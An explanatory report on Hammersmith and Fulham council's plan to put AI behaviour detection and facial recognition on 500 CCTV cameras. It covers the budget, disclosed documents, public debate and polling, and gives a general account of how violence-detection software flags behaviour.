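# Hammersmith and Fulham's plan for AI surveillance on 500 CCTV cameras

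## What the council approved and what was disclosed in April 2026

Hammersmith and Fulham council, in west London, runs one of the densest networks of public CCTV cameras in Britain. In September 2025 its cabinet, the small group of councillors who take the council's main decisions, approved £3.2 million for new surveillance technology, including artificial intelligence (AI) software for 500 existing cameras. In April 2026 the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch disclosed documents about the planned uses of that software. Its summary, *Council plans to wire AI surveillance into 500 CCTV cameras* (2026), lists functions that were missing from the report the cabinet had voted on, including the detection of "aggressive" behaviour.

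### The network and its control room

The borough has more than 180,000 residents and the stadiums of three professional football clubs (Chelsea, Fulham and Queens Park Rangers), according to Caloisi's trade press article *Hammersmith and Fulham upgrades CCTV network with AI-enhanced coverage*. The council's cameras cover streets, parks and housing estates, and council operators run all of them day and night from a control room in Hammersmith. The operators switch between live feeds, look for offences in progress, decide how to respond, and talk by radio to police officers and to the Law Enforcement Team, the council's own uniformed patrol. In the financial year 2023/24, they captured 4,896 incidents on camera, and council officers helped the Metropolitan Police arrest 535 people, according to *Facial Recognition Ruled Out for Local CCTV Network* (2024) by the local news site FulhamSW6.

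The control room has also shared its service with Kensington and Chelsea for several years and began a partnership with Westminster in July 2024. By September 2025 it was monitoring 100 cameras in Westminster. The council counts on income from boroughs that buy the service to fund part of the new technology.

Published figures for the number of cameras in the borough vary. Officers told a committee in July 2024 that there were more than 2,000 across streets and housing estates. The press announcement of the 2025 investment, Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *New CCTV technology to help Met Police fight crime*, gives more than 2,500. In August 2026 the figure was more than 2,200, including 875 along high streets, according to FulhamSW6's *CCTV Team Helps Catch Fulham Palace Road Burglary Suspect* (2026). The first figure is compatible with the other two, but the last two imply a fall of about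 300 cameras in eleven months, when the network was still growing. The most likely explanation is that the counts included different things (mobile units, for example, or the cameras in Westminster), though none of the three statements specifies which cameras were counted. On any of these counts, the 500 cameras in the AI plan make up between a fifth and a quarter of the network.

### The technologies in the plan

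Video analytics is software that automatically analyses camera footage and labels the people, objects or events in it. If a white van turns into a side street, the software attaches labels such as "van" and "white" to that part of the picture, along with the time and camera number. A computer can then search the labels far faster than a person could watch the footage. The software can also analyse live footage and send an alert that directs an operator to a particular camera when it detects something it has been set to look for.

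Behaviour detection is video analytics designed to recognise what people are doing, such as fighting, falling or loitering. It differs from spotting a van or a knife because a behaviour is a pattern of movement over time and has no fixed shape or colour.

Facial recognition is used to identify people. Live facial recognition scans the face of everyone who passes a camera and compares it in real time with a watchlist, a set of images of people whom the police or another body want to find. Retrospective facial recognition is used after the event, when an operator or police officer starts with one face and searches for it in recorded footage or a database. A council can buy either type without behaviour detection, or behaviour detection without either type, although manufacturers often sell all three in one product.

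### A "no" in 2024 and a vote in 2025

The 2025 decision added to an earlier camera programme. In 2022 the council announced it would spend £5.4 million over five years to enlarge and modernise its camera network. It already had the highest density of cameras of any local authority in the country, according to Hammersmith & Fulham Council (2022). By July 2024 officers were describing a four-year programme with the same budget, due to end in 2025/26.

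That first programme also included AI. On 24 July 2024 Neil Thurlow, then the council's director of public protection, told a committee of councillors that operators looking for someone in a red dress on King Street could enter that description and the network would locate the person. The committee's chair, Nikos Souslous, asked whether the police were using facial recognition in the borough and whether the council's cameras would. Thurlow answered that the Metropolitan Police had recently used it once, on Hammersmith Broadway, with around a dozen arrests, and would probably do so again. He said of the council's network, "Are we going to be using facial recognition in our system? No."

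That answer stood for less than fourteen months. On 15 August 2025 the council gave notice of a decision to invest in "CCTV and related AI opportunities". The council's official record (Hammersmith & Fulham Council, 2025) lists Thurlow as the contact officer and shows that the cabinet approved the recommendations due before it on 15 September. FulhamSW6's *AI Powered Surveillance to Be Introduced Across the Borough* (2025) pointed out that the vote reversed the position he had given in 2024. An officer's reply in committee does not bind a cabinet, but the change came before the upgrade Thurlow had been describing was complete.

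The cabinet approved both forms of facial recognition, which belong to different parts of the scheme. For live facial recognition, the council plans 20 new cameras, two at each of ten places it regards as crime hotspots. The sites include Uxbridge Road outside Shepherd's Bush Market, Wood Lane outside the Westfield shopping centre, and King Street. These cameras would compare faces with "a defined police database", and the cabinet report called the idea "heavily contingent on police support". The council has promised that a trained operator will check every match before the police act on it.

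Retrospective facial recognition, by contrast, comes with the AI upgrade of the 500 existing cameras. According to the cabinet report, as quoted by FulhamSW6, it would let the council search footage automatically to "track the routes taken by criminals across the borough". Readers of the press announcement could easily miss this, because its passage on the 500 cameras promises to track suspects, search thousands of hours of footage in seconds, detect weapons and track vehicles, but does not mention searching by face.

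Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Strengthening Public Safety through Investment in CCTV* records that the full council, in which all the borough's councillors sit, unanimously passed a motion backing the investment, after speeches from the ruling Labour group and the opposition. Souslous, who had asked Thurlow about facial recognition, seconded the motion. It covers vehicle tracking, live and retrospective facial recognition, and loudspeakers, and describes the purpose of the 500-camera upgrade as "better retrospective searching of footage to solve crimes". It does not mention behaviour detection. The unanimous vote is good evidence of cross-party support for the investment and for facial recognition, but it does not show what councillors thought about software that judges conduct.

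### Where the £3.2 million goes

The cabinet report puts the total cost at £3.203 million over three financial years, from 2025/26 to 2027/28. It assigns £1.5 million to "AI cameras", £1 million to cameras in parks and about £0.7 million to everything else. The council justified the parks spending by citing an increase in reports of assaults and anti-social behaviour there. Its announcement also lists loudspeakers on 50 cameras for staff to address people on the street, spotlights on another 50, and possible trials of drones to tackle fly-tipping (illegal waste dumping).

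The round figure of £3 million often appears next to the 500 cameras as though it were their price. Big Brother Watch, for instance, wrote that the council was spending £3 million to put AI surveillance into 500 cameras. That would come to more than £6,000 a camera. If the whole of the "AI cameras" line went on the 500, the cost would be £3,000 each, and less again if the same line has to pay for the 20 live facial recognition cameras. So the upgrade that has caused most of the controversy accounts for less than half of the money, and a critic who wants to weigh its cost against its benefits should start from £1.5 million at most. (Running costs are another matter: software of this kind usually needs licences and maintenance for as long as it is in use.)

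When the cabinet voted, the council had identified funding for 2025/26 only. For the rest, it expected to use income from other boroughs and existing and future developer contributions, which are payments that builders make to a council in connection with planning permission. The press announcement, however, presented the three-year investment as funded from these two sources. Funding for the later years depends partly on how much gets built in the borough and on whether neighbouring boroughs keep buying its CCTV services.

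The number 500 is also provisional. It is the council's working figure for how many existing cameras it will connect to analytics servers, the central computers that run the software. The cameras themselves can stay as they are, because the servers analyse the pictures they already send. The council could in principle connect more or fewer cameras later without any visible change in the street, and a resident could not tell by looking at a camera whether it was one of the 500.

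### What the documents added

The functions listed in the cabinet report are vehicle tracking, following a suspect from one camera to the next, fast searches of recorded footage, crowd alerts, and knife recognition. The AI upgrade would also allow "other tools that will make more effective use of the camera system", according to the report.

Ten weeks after the vote, *Update on AI Governance and Adoption* (Altun, 2025) gave a wider description of the £3.2 million upgrade, which it said included live and retrospective facial recognition and "object and behavioural analytics capabilities". The paper, dated 24 November 2025 and written by a strategy lead in the digital services department, surveyed the council's AI projects for its Policy and Oversight Board. "Object" analytics would cover the vehicles and knives in the September report, and "behavioural" analytics is another term for behaviour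 detection. The phrase appears in one entry in a list of nine tools, between a program that sorts housing complaints and one that translates documents, and the entry does not specify which behaviours the council had in mind. The paper also describes a new Ethics Board that reviews the council's AI tools.

Rowe, a trade journalist, similarly reported in *West London public space CCTV* that the council was exploring "real-time object detection, behaviour analysis and pattern recognition". The article is about the software that the control room uses to manage its cameras.

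By the time of the disclosure on 21 April 2026, the council's interest in behaviour detection had been on record for almost five months. Big Brother Watch added details, saying the documents show that the plans include detecting slips and falls, identifying and tracking vehicles, and detecting "aggressive" behaviour. The Telegraph ran the story under a headline about AI cameras that would spot "suspicious behaviour".

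| Function | Cabinet report, September 2025 | Disclosed documents, as summarised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking vehicles | Listed | Listed, with vehicle identification |
| Following a suspect across cameras | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Searching recorded footage, including by face | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Alerts about crowds | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Recognising knives | Listed | Not mentioned |
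| Detecting slips and falls | Not listed | Listed |
| Detecting aggressive behaviour | Not listed | Listed |
| Detecting suspicious behaviour | Not listed | In the Telegraph's headline and a campaigner's comment only |

The gaps in the right-hand column mean little, because Big Brother Watch published a summary of only a few lines and the documents may well include functions it left out. The gaps in the middle column matter more, because the cabinet had the September report in front of it. Vehicle tracking is the only function that appears in both columns. Of the other functions in the September list, crowd alerts come closest to behaviour detection, but software can estimate how many people are in a crowd without judging what any of them is doing. Detecting aggression requires that judgement. A councillor who had read the September report closely would have known that the software might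 count people and look for knives, and could have guessed from the words about "other tools" that more functions would follow, but would not have learned from the list that the software might classify someone's conduct as aggressive.

The evidence for "suspicious behaviour" as a function is weaker than for the others. The phrase appears in quotation marks in the newspaper's headline, and in a comment by Big Brother Watch's head of research and investigations, who objected that such software would flag ordinary behaviour. It does not appear in the group's own list of functions, either in April or in a second post on 6 May, *London Council goes FULL ORWELL* (2026), which repeats the same three items: falls, vehicles and aggression. The quotation marks suggest that the phrase comes from the documents, but the headline does not show whether "suspicious" means something narrow, such as a person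 climbing a fence, or something as broad as an operator's hunch.

Big Brother Watch's summary also does not make clear what kind of documents these were. A signed contract that specified aggression detection would be a commitment. A supplier's list of features would show only what the product can do, and an early planning note might show only what someone at the council once hoped for. The group uses the word "plans", which fits all three. Later reports from the borough make the weakest reading less likely, at least for aggression detection.

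### What was in place by the end of August 2026

The council had begun to buy the software before the disclosure. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Direct award for enhanced CCTV technology* (2025), a notice of 16 December 2025, announced a decision due in January 2026 to add "AI assisted operations" to the camera system. A direct award is a contract that a public body gives to a supplier of its choice without a competition. The decision lay with the council's executive director of place, a senior official, so the cabinet did not have to vote again. The notice put the purchase in a category for capital spending of up to £1.5 million. This limit equals the "AI cameras" line in the budget, but the match may be a coincidence because the category looks like a standard spending band. The notice does not name a supplier.

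In May 2026 Labour won re-election in the borough, so the party that had approved the scheme stayed in charge of carrying it out.

On 9 August FulhamSW6 reported that the council was rolling out new AI-capable cameras, "designed to automatically detect knives and aggressive behaviour", and had installed the first at Shepherds Bush Green. This is the best evidence so far that aggression detection was a real part of the programme. The September plan was to connect existing cameras to servers, whereas this camera was new, so the council may be doing both or may have changed its approach. The borough already had some cameras with built-in analytics. Caloisi describes 60 multi-sensor units from Hanwha Vision that the council ordered to replace ageing analogue equipment, but does not specify what their software detects.

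A camera may not be using every detection function it was designed with. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) explains that buyers of such cameras can choose which functions to switch on, and some councils that own cameras capable of facial recognition have never turned it on. It is not known whether the camera at Shepherds Bush Green was sending alerts about aggressive behaviour to the control room in August or was only capable of doing so.

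In August 2026 the council told Liberty Investigates, a team of investigative journalists, that its live facial recognition cameras were not yet operating but that it had not scrapped the project. By then, two other English councils had enabled facial recognition, Preston on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Hammersmith and Fulham's scheme needs more from the police than theirs do, and the police were busy with their own programme. When the cabinet voted, the Metropolitan Police had one pilot site for fixed live facial recognition cameras, in Croydon, south London. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the force had announced plans to install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year. The announcement shows that the force's leaders are enthusiastic about the technology, but it does not commit them to supporting a council's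 cameras.

Residents could still have had their faces scanned by police in the meantime. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition deployment record 2026* (2026) lists an operation on Uxbridge Road in Shepherds Bush on 17 February 2026 that lasted five hours and fourteen minutes. Uxbridge Road is also on the council's list of camera sites. The police operation was separate from the council's scheme, and anyone who saw facial recognition in Shepherds Bush that winter did not see the cameras that the cabinet had approved.

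In its August statement, the council addressed only the live cameras. It did not say how many of the 500 cameras it has connected, or whether operators can already search recorded footage by face, which is the form of facial recognition the cabinet included in the 500-camera upgrade.

The supplier of the behaviour detection software is also unknown. The control room manages its cameras through Genetec's Security Center platform, which a contractor called North installed to replace three older systems that did not work together. Rowe reports that the council chose Genetec partly for its open architecture, which lets equipment and software from other companies connect to it, so the behaviour detection software may come from another company. Until the council names the product, nobody outside can look up how it performed in tests or find out what its maker counts as aggression.

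## The arguments for and against the scheme

Most of the public argument about the scheme dates from September 2025, about ten weeks before a council paper mentioned "behavioural analytics". So nearly everything that named people have said for or against the scheme is about facial recognition, and only a few statements are about software that assesses people's behaviour.

### The council's case

The council defends the scheme by pointing to a shortage of police. "With police resources badly stretched across London, we have stepped in," wrote Sharon Lea in *Fighting back with AI*, an article putting the council's case in The MJ, a magazine for local government managers. The council says it also spends £4.85 million a year on its Law Enforcement Team, and it has a £1 million unit that deals with gangs, violence and exploitation. The £3.2 million for new technology comes to a little over £1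 million a year, less than a quarter of what it spends on the team. These figures count against the suspicion that the council is buying software to avoid employing people.

The control room has too few operators to watch all of its 2,000-plus live pictures at once, so nobody sees most of the footage unless someone reports an incident and an operator goes back through the recordings. According to the cabinet report, quoted by FulhamSW6, AI tools would help by "increasing CCTV operator efficiency and response times". The press announcement said facial recognition would cut the time needed to identify a criminal from hours to seconds.

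This is also the best argument for behaviour detection, since an operator who gets an alert about a fight knows which of the 2,000 pictures to look at. In their reported remarks on the scheme, councillors talked about faces, evidence and catching offenders. They did not make this argument or mention aggressive or suspicious behaviour.

Stephen Cowan, the council's leader, gave the cabinet a different reason on 15 September 2025. He said the criminal justice system "has been broken for a long time" and blamed austerity for making it hard to get people through the courts. The council therefore wanted "evidence that goes above and beyond", according to the BBC's *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV*. Presumably he meant that defendants who face clear footage are more likely to plead guilty, and juries more likely to convict. Better footage might reduce the number of cases that need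 a full trial, though it would not increase the courts' capacity. The argument is stronger for retrospective facial recognition, which helps an operator piece together a suspect's route after a crime, than for behaviour detection, which adds evidence mainly when an alert makes an operator turn a camera in time to record what happens.

Rowan Ree, the cabinet member for finance, told a local reporter in 2025 that crime was "the big issue that we're tackling at the moment" and that the council would use any tools it could get. Cowan said parents should know their children are safe on the streets and women should feel secure coming home at night. Surveys by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Metropolitan Police, give him some support. According to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview*, 43% of Londoners were worried about crime in their area in the year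 to June 2026, and only 60% of women felt safe after dark. The share who were worried had fallen by four points over the year, and the share of women who felt safe had risen by three.

The council has responded to fears of mistakes by promising that operators will check every facial recognition match. Its announcement contains no similar promise about alerts for behaviour, although an operator would be the natural person to receive them. Rebecca Harvey, the cabinet member responsible for community safety, moved the motion in which the full council affirmed that new tools would "go hand in hand with robust policies, transparency and oversight", according to the council's minutes. In 2024 Neil Thurlow assured councillors that the camera programme would comply with the "highest ethics".

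The council earns income from watching other boroughs' cameras, which gives it another motive for the scheme, though its speakers do not cite this as a reason. If software lets the same number of operators cover more cameras, the council can take on more of this work without hiring staff in proportion. The cabinet report promised "an exceptionally advanced level" of capability, which would presumably also make the service easier to sell. The council therefore has a commercial interest in the reputation of its own software and a reason to welcome outside checks on how well the software performs, though this does not make the safety arguments insincere.

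### The case against

Big Brother Watch has led the opposition. Jasleen Chaggar, its legal and policy officer, objected in the group's *Council facial recognition plans mark "unprecedented level of mass surveillance"* (2025) that live facial recognition would subject residents to "24-hour real-time identity checks". She also objected that the council would keep footage of people "going about their everyday lives" to review their movements later. The group told the BBC that the plan "marks the end of privacy in the public space as we know it".

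The council argues that software would make stored footage faster to search, and critics object to it for the same reason. Someone who walks down King Street today appears on several recordings, but hardly anyone will ever look at them because doing so takes hours. The work involved has protected privacy, though nobody planned it that way. Once software can find a face across the connected cameras in seconds, the council can trace an ordinary resident's afternoon as easily as a burglar's. Both sides expect searching to become far easier, but they disagree about whether residents should trust the people who do it.

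Chaggar's answer was that residents have no rules to rely on. She said that nobody had promised a framework, that there was no legislation, and that a legal challenge was under way. She asked whether the council would use the technology to monitor fly-tippers or enforce parking fines. The first half of that question has some basis, because the council's announcement names tracking fly-tippers among the everyday uses of its existing cameras. (It does not propose to do so by face.)

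Big Brother Watch objected to behaviour detection seven months later, in April 2026, on different grounds. Its head of research and investigations predicted that software looking for "aggression" or "suspicious behaviour" would flag ordinary behaviour as concerning. The group's short post does not elaborate, but a likely reason is that the software can misread what someone is doing. Teenagers play-fighting, fans celebrating outside one of the borough's stadiums and a man pacing while on the phone might all resemble what the software is trained to detect. These errors can be harder to check than those of facial recognition, which typically confuses one person with another, so that an operator can compare two photographs. An operator can usually tell within seconds whether people are throwing punches, but has no such test for whether someone is "suspicious", and may find it harder to decide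 that nothing is wrong when the software has just singled that person out.

Other opponents have concentrated on facial recognition elsewhere. In August 2026, Liberty Investigates found that Preston and North Tyneside councils had introduced it without consulting the public. Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called this "nothing short of egregious". That criticism would be harder to make of Hammersmith and Fulham's live cameras, because the council announced them well before switching any on, although announcing them is not the same as consulting the public. The criticism applies better to behaviour detection, which was missing from the cabinet's list of functions.

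In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, writing as a Green member of the London Assembly, recommended that the Metropolitan Police stop using live facial recognition immediately. Her argument was partly about cost. The police say the technology lets them do more for public safety than they could without it, and she replied that they cannot prove this while the true cost of deployments remains unpublished. The question of cost also applies to a council that could spend its money on more patrols.

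Big Brother Watch uses strong language against facial recognition, but it is unclear whether the group would oppose the technology whatever the rules. In a statement on the Metropolitan Police's plan for fixed cameras, the group's head of advocacy, Jack Coulson, compared walking past them to entering a "digital police line-up" (Big Brother Watch, 2026). No safeguard could meet that objection, because it applies even if the cameras never make a mistake. Two weeks later, in *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (Big Brother Watch, 2026), he said that the police must stop using it "until strict laws regulating this Orwellian technology are passed", which does not rule out some use afterwards.

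Little opposition within the borough is on record. Three opposition councillors, Jose Afonso, Liam Downer-Sanderson and Adrian Pascu-Tulbure, spoke in the debate before the council voted unanimously for Harvey's motion. The minutes list the speakers but do not record what they said, so the three may have voiced reservations before voting in favour.

The BBC interviewed two residents, who disagreed. Liah Opah, 19, said she was "really happy" about the plans and that they would reassure people like her who feel unsafe walking around the borough. Annie, 35, said that cameras did not make her feel safer, because they help only after something has happened, and that she would prefer prevention. Behaviour detection could in principle address her concern better than searching recordings by face, because an alert might bring help while a fight was still going on. Two interviews are too few to show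 how common either view is.

### Support with conditions

In June 2026 Akiko Hart, director of the human rights organisation Liberty, responded to the Metropolitan Police's plan for fixed facial recognition cameras in central London by saying that safeguards, oversight and transparency should have come first. She told Foot that the police should "pause their use of the technology, not expand it" until the dedicated legal framework the government has committed to is in place. Hart was talking about police facial recognition. Applied to Hammersmith and Fulham, her reasoning would mean keeping the 20 live cameras switched off for now, but it does not show what Liberty would accept from software that looks for fights or falls.

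The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, voted by 14 to 3 to support the Metropolitan Police's continued use of live facial recognition in a motion of 2 July, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Members said the technology could play an important role "when deployed lawfully and transparently". They acknowledged that many Londoners have legitimate concerns, but held that "robust and tightly controlled safeguards are now in place" and welcomed a recent High Court ruling in the force's favour. The Assembly's majority and Liberty both want rules, but they disagree about whether the present ones are good enough.

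The Assembly also asked the mayor and the commissioner to write to every London borough council, to reassure them and to ask whether they support deployment in their areas. Hammersmith and Fulham, by contrast, depends on police support for its own live cameras. The motion covers live facial recognition by the police, so councillors elsewhere could not cite it as backing for council-run cameras or behaviour detection.

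The government asked in a consultation whether a new law on police use of biometrics should also cover "inferential" technology, which analyses a person's body and movements to infer emotions or actions. Software that detects aggression fits this description closely. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, replied that such technology could significantly affect privacy and civil liberties, and that bringing it under the law would allow an oversight body to set standards for accuracy and bias.

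It also suggested in its answers that the police might need permission from an independent body for "novel or experimental" uses whose accuracy is not yet fully understood. It argued that intrusive technology should be reserved for serious harm, not "low-level or routine activities". Hammersmith and Fulham wants to use its cameras against anti-social behaviour as well as violence, so part of its plan might not meet that standard.

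The consultation was about law enforcement organisations, so a council control room might fall outside the resulting law. The association warned that a law confined to law enforcement would leave councils and private companies free not to comply, which could undermine public confidence. It also asked for new funding if councils had to comply.

Members of the safer and stronger communities committee have proposed guidance for councillors. According to Liberty Investigates, it would urge them to ask residents for their views on surveillance, especially when a council is trialling AI or facial recognition. The reference to AI is broad enough to include behaviour detection. However, the guidance would be advisory, so a council could ignore it.

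In *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*, Peters (2026) reported in September that councils across England also wanted more regulation of facial recognition while the sector was increasing its use of the technology. Councils can have a practical reason for this, since clear rules would also protect them from legal challenges.

### What Londoners think

In June 2026 Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said of live facial recognition that "around 80 per cent of Londoners support its use". He did not name a survey in the statement Foot quotes, but the figure is close to MOPAC's results. In the year to June 2026, 77% of Londoners supported police use of live facial recognition "to identify violent criminals", down from 84% a year earlier.

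MOPAC's survey is unusually large, with interviewers visiting more than 19,000 residents a year at home, about 600 in each borough (MOPAC, 2026). Even if only some of them were asked this question, a fall of seven points is too big to be chance. One possible cause is lower trust in the Metropolitan Police, which fell by four points over the same year. In results from late 2022, MOPAC found that people who distrusted the force were around 25 points less likely to support facial recognition. At that rate, the loss of trust would explain only about one of the seven points.

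In the 2022 results, 80% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals, but support varied between groups. It was 22 percentage points lower among LGBT+ Londoners, eight points lower among people of mixed ethnicity, and eight points higher among people aged 65 and over.

Two months after Rowley's statement, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported less favourable figures from the polling company Opinium. In London, 72% of respondents wanted the public to have a say in how facial recognition is used, two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and half saw a risk of racial bias. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) had reported the national results in May, so the interviews were already several months old when Jaffer's article appeared.

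Opinium polled 2,000 British adults for Face Int, a company that sells facial verification and describes itself as "privacy-first", so Face Int had a commercial reason to ask about privacy worries. Opinium ran the survey online and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, employment and political views, according to IT Brief UK. If Londoners made up their normal share of the sample, about 260 took part, and the margin of error for their results is about six points either way.

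The two sets of figures are compatible. In the Opinium poll, 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, not far below MOPAC's 77%. More than half said the police should use it only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, a view closer to the conditional position than to either side's campaign. Rowley's summary left out the purpose given in MOPAC's question, and support for using the technology to catch violent criminals does not imply support for every use. Chaggar also went beyond the data when she said, in response to the Opinium results, that most people see the technology as "Orwellian mass surveillance". In the national results, 57% called it a step towards a surveillance state, but 54% also agreed that people who have committed no crime should not worry about the police using it.

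Survey wording affects support for AI in general even more. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology* (2026) reports a survey of over a thousand Londoners by the research company Public First. More people opposed the police using AI "generally" than supported it, but when the interviewers described particular uses, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders, support rose to 60% or more for almost every one.

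| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPAC, year to June 2026 | Londoners, from a survey of over 19,000 a year | Police use of live facial recognition to identify violent criminals | 77% support |
| Opinium for Face Int, early 2026, in Jaffer | Londoners, probably about 260 of a national sample of 2,000 | Some use of facial recognition by the police | 70% support |
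| Same survey | Same | Public to have a say in how facial recognition is used | 72% in favour |
| Public First, June 2026, in Police Foundation | Over 1,000 Londoners | Police use of AI "generally" | 33% support, 40% oppose |
| Same survey | Same | Particular police uses of AI, such as linking crimes | 60% or more support for almost every use |

A national poll also showed majority support for facial recognition when its purpose was stated. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that 64% supported and 17% opposed government funding for 40 vans that would scan faces "to identify wanted criminals".

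None of these questions was about behaviour detection or council-run cameras. Public First found that many more Londoners trust the Metropolitan Police than trust local government, so a council cannot assume that support for police cameras extends to its own. The nearest evidence on behaviour detection comes from the Police Foundation's focus groups, whose 36 participants accepted AI for searching and spotting patterns but consistently rejected the idea that it should replace human judgement. They might well welcome software that alerts an operator to a fight but object to software that classifies people as suspicious.

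### The questions in dispute

The positions part on five questions:

1. **Does behaviour detection work on ordinary streets?** The council needs alerts that are right often enough to repay an operator's attention. Big Brother Watch expects the software to flag people who are doing nothing wrong.
2. **Would the scheme reduce crime?** Cowan and Ree present the technology as a way to catch offenders and make streets safer. Annie doubts that cameras prevent anything, and Garbett wants to see costs set against results.
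3. **Who would bear the errors?** The council relies on operators to catch mistakes before they reach anyone. Its critics ask what happens to the people whom the software picks out wrongly, and whether some groups would face this more often than others.
4. **Would the uses spread?** The council describes a system for fighting crime and anti-social behaviour. Chaggar asks what would stop it from using the same system for parking fines.
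5. **Are the law and the oversight strong enough?** The London Assembly's majority is satisfied with the safeguards on police facial recognition, while Liberty wants a new law first. The Local Government Association wants that law to cover inferences about behaviour as well, and Hammersmith and Fulham has so far promised policies and oversight of its own.

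## How the software flags behaviour and follows people

The supplier of Hammersmith and Fulham's behaviour detection software is still not publicly known. One candidate is Genetec, whose platform runs the borough's cameras. In a January 2026 customer case study, the company wrote that the council's next phase would make more use of Genetec's own advanced modules. It listed behaviour analysis among the tools that would become essential as the service grew, but did not name a product. Products of this kind share most of their components, and published research shows how they detect an event such as a scuffle on the pavement and alert the control room.

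### From the camera to the alert

If 500 cameras each record 25 frames a second, they produce 12,500 frames every second. Analysing all of them would take a lot of computing power, so many systems begin by sampling. The violence detector in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each short clip. If a clip lasts five seconds and contains 125 frames, that is about one frame every third of a second, so a quick punch can fall mostly between two sampled frames.

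The same system shrinks every frame to 224 by 224 pixels. According to Caloisi, some of the borough's newer cameras record at up to 4K (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). A person who takes up a tenth of the height of a 4K frame shrinks from 216 pixels tall to about 22. A raised arm may still be visible at that size, but a small object in the hand almost certainly will not be.

One way to avoid this is to find the people first. An object detector is a model (software that has learned a task from examples) that draws a box around each person, vehicle or bag in a picture and labels it. Later steps can then focus on the boxes rather than the empty road. *Vi-SAFE* (2025) describes a system that combines an object detector with a second model that analyses how the scene changes over time. In a standard test, the second model classified 77.0% of clips correctly by itself and 88.0% when combined with the detector.

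Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next. People move only a little in a twenty-fifth of a second, so the box that overlaps most with the old one probably contains the same person, and the software gives it the same number. The software needs this step to detect anything that depends on duration, such as loitering. Tracking fails most often when people cross paths or disappear behind a bus. The software may then swap two people's numbers, or give someone a new number and restart their timing from zero.

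The software also needs to describe how people are moving. Pose estimation places points on the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips and knees and joins them into a stick figure. Optical flow calculates how far each small patch of the picture has moved since the previous frame, without locating body parts, so a swinging arm appears as a patch of fast motion against a still background. *Towards Adaptive Fusion of Multimodal Deep Networks for Human Action Recognition* (2025) recommends combining optical flow with the ordinary colour frames to capture both what is in the scene and how it moves.

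The system then calculates a score for the clip, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a closer resemblance to violence. It raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a clip that scores 0.81 raises an alert and one that scores 0.79 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more real fights but also produces more false alerts, so every setting is a compromise. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare fights are on that street, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten such alerts are correct.

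Live footage has no natural beginning or end, so the software scores it in overlapping pieces. Jung, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling*, give the arithmetic. For footage of length L, pieces of length W and a step of S between the start of one piece and the next, the number of pieces is

N = (L − W) / S + 1.

If the system splits ten seconds of footage into two-second pieces that start one second apart, it gets nine pieces and scores each one. The team, from the South Korean company PIA-SPACE, chose pieces of one or two seconds because the violent act in a typical CCTV clip of 5 to 30 seconds lasts only about that long. Within each piece, their system uses all the frames it can to avoid missing a punch that falls between sampled frames.

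The alert goes to an operator, typically with the camera's location and a few seconds of video. Its other effects depend on the system's design. In the 16-frame system from 2026, a positive result makes the computer preserve the footage as possible evidence, but viewing it requires separate permission. A council could set its software to respond to an alert by starting a recording, turning a movable camera towards the scene, or notifying the patrol.

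Few products use all of these steps. A loitering alarm, for example, may need only the boxes and a timer. Jung and colleagues feed whole frames to one large model, with no separate stage for tracking or stick figures.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Systems differ most in the scoring step, and those differences matter to anyone who wants to know why the software flagged a particular person.

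The oldest method is a rule written by hand. An engineer draws a zone on the picture of a station entrance and sets the software to raise an alert when the same person stays inside it for more than ten minutes. A fall rule might look for the box around a person changing from tall to wide within a second and staying wide for five. An aggression rule might look for raised arms, or for a wrist moving quickly towards another person's head. Rules are crude and flag plenty of people who are waiting for a friend or hailing a taxi. Their advantage is that anyone can inspect them. A resident who learned that the loitering limit outside Hammersmith station was ten minutes could argue that it should be thirty.

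A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a written rule. Developers sort clips into "violence" and "normal" and run them through a model repeatedly. After each prediction, a training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next prediction on a similar clip will be closer to the label. The developers trained the 2026 system this way, drawing on a pool of 6,105 labelled clips for both training and testing. The part that analyses single frames had already been trained to recognise everyday things using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the developers added a part that relates the 16 frames to one another.

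A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the violent training clips from the ordinary ones, which may not be the violence. If most of the fights took place at night and most of the ordinary scenes in daylight, darkness will raise the score. The model consists of millions of numbers, so the developers cannot work out its rule by inspecting it and have to find such mistakes by testing. A council that buys a classifier can change the threshold but usually cannot correct what the model has learned.

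Anomaly detectors do not need examples of violence to learn from. Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, describes software that continuously learns what activity is typical in a scene and alerts staff to unusual motion. A common technique is to train a model on ordinary footage to predict each frame from the previous ones. The model predicts common events, such as people walking along a pavement, more accurately than events that were rare in its training footage, so its prediction error can be used as an anomaly score.

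Unusual behaviour can be harmless. The borough has three football grounds, and several thousand supporters walking down the middle of Fulham Road are unusual on most days but almost always harmless. A wheelchair user on a quiet path or a group praying in a park might be unusual too. Software that keeps learning also has the opposite problem. If fights break out at the same corner every Friday night, it gradually comes to treat them as typical.

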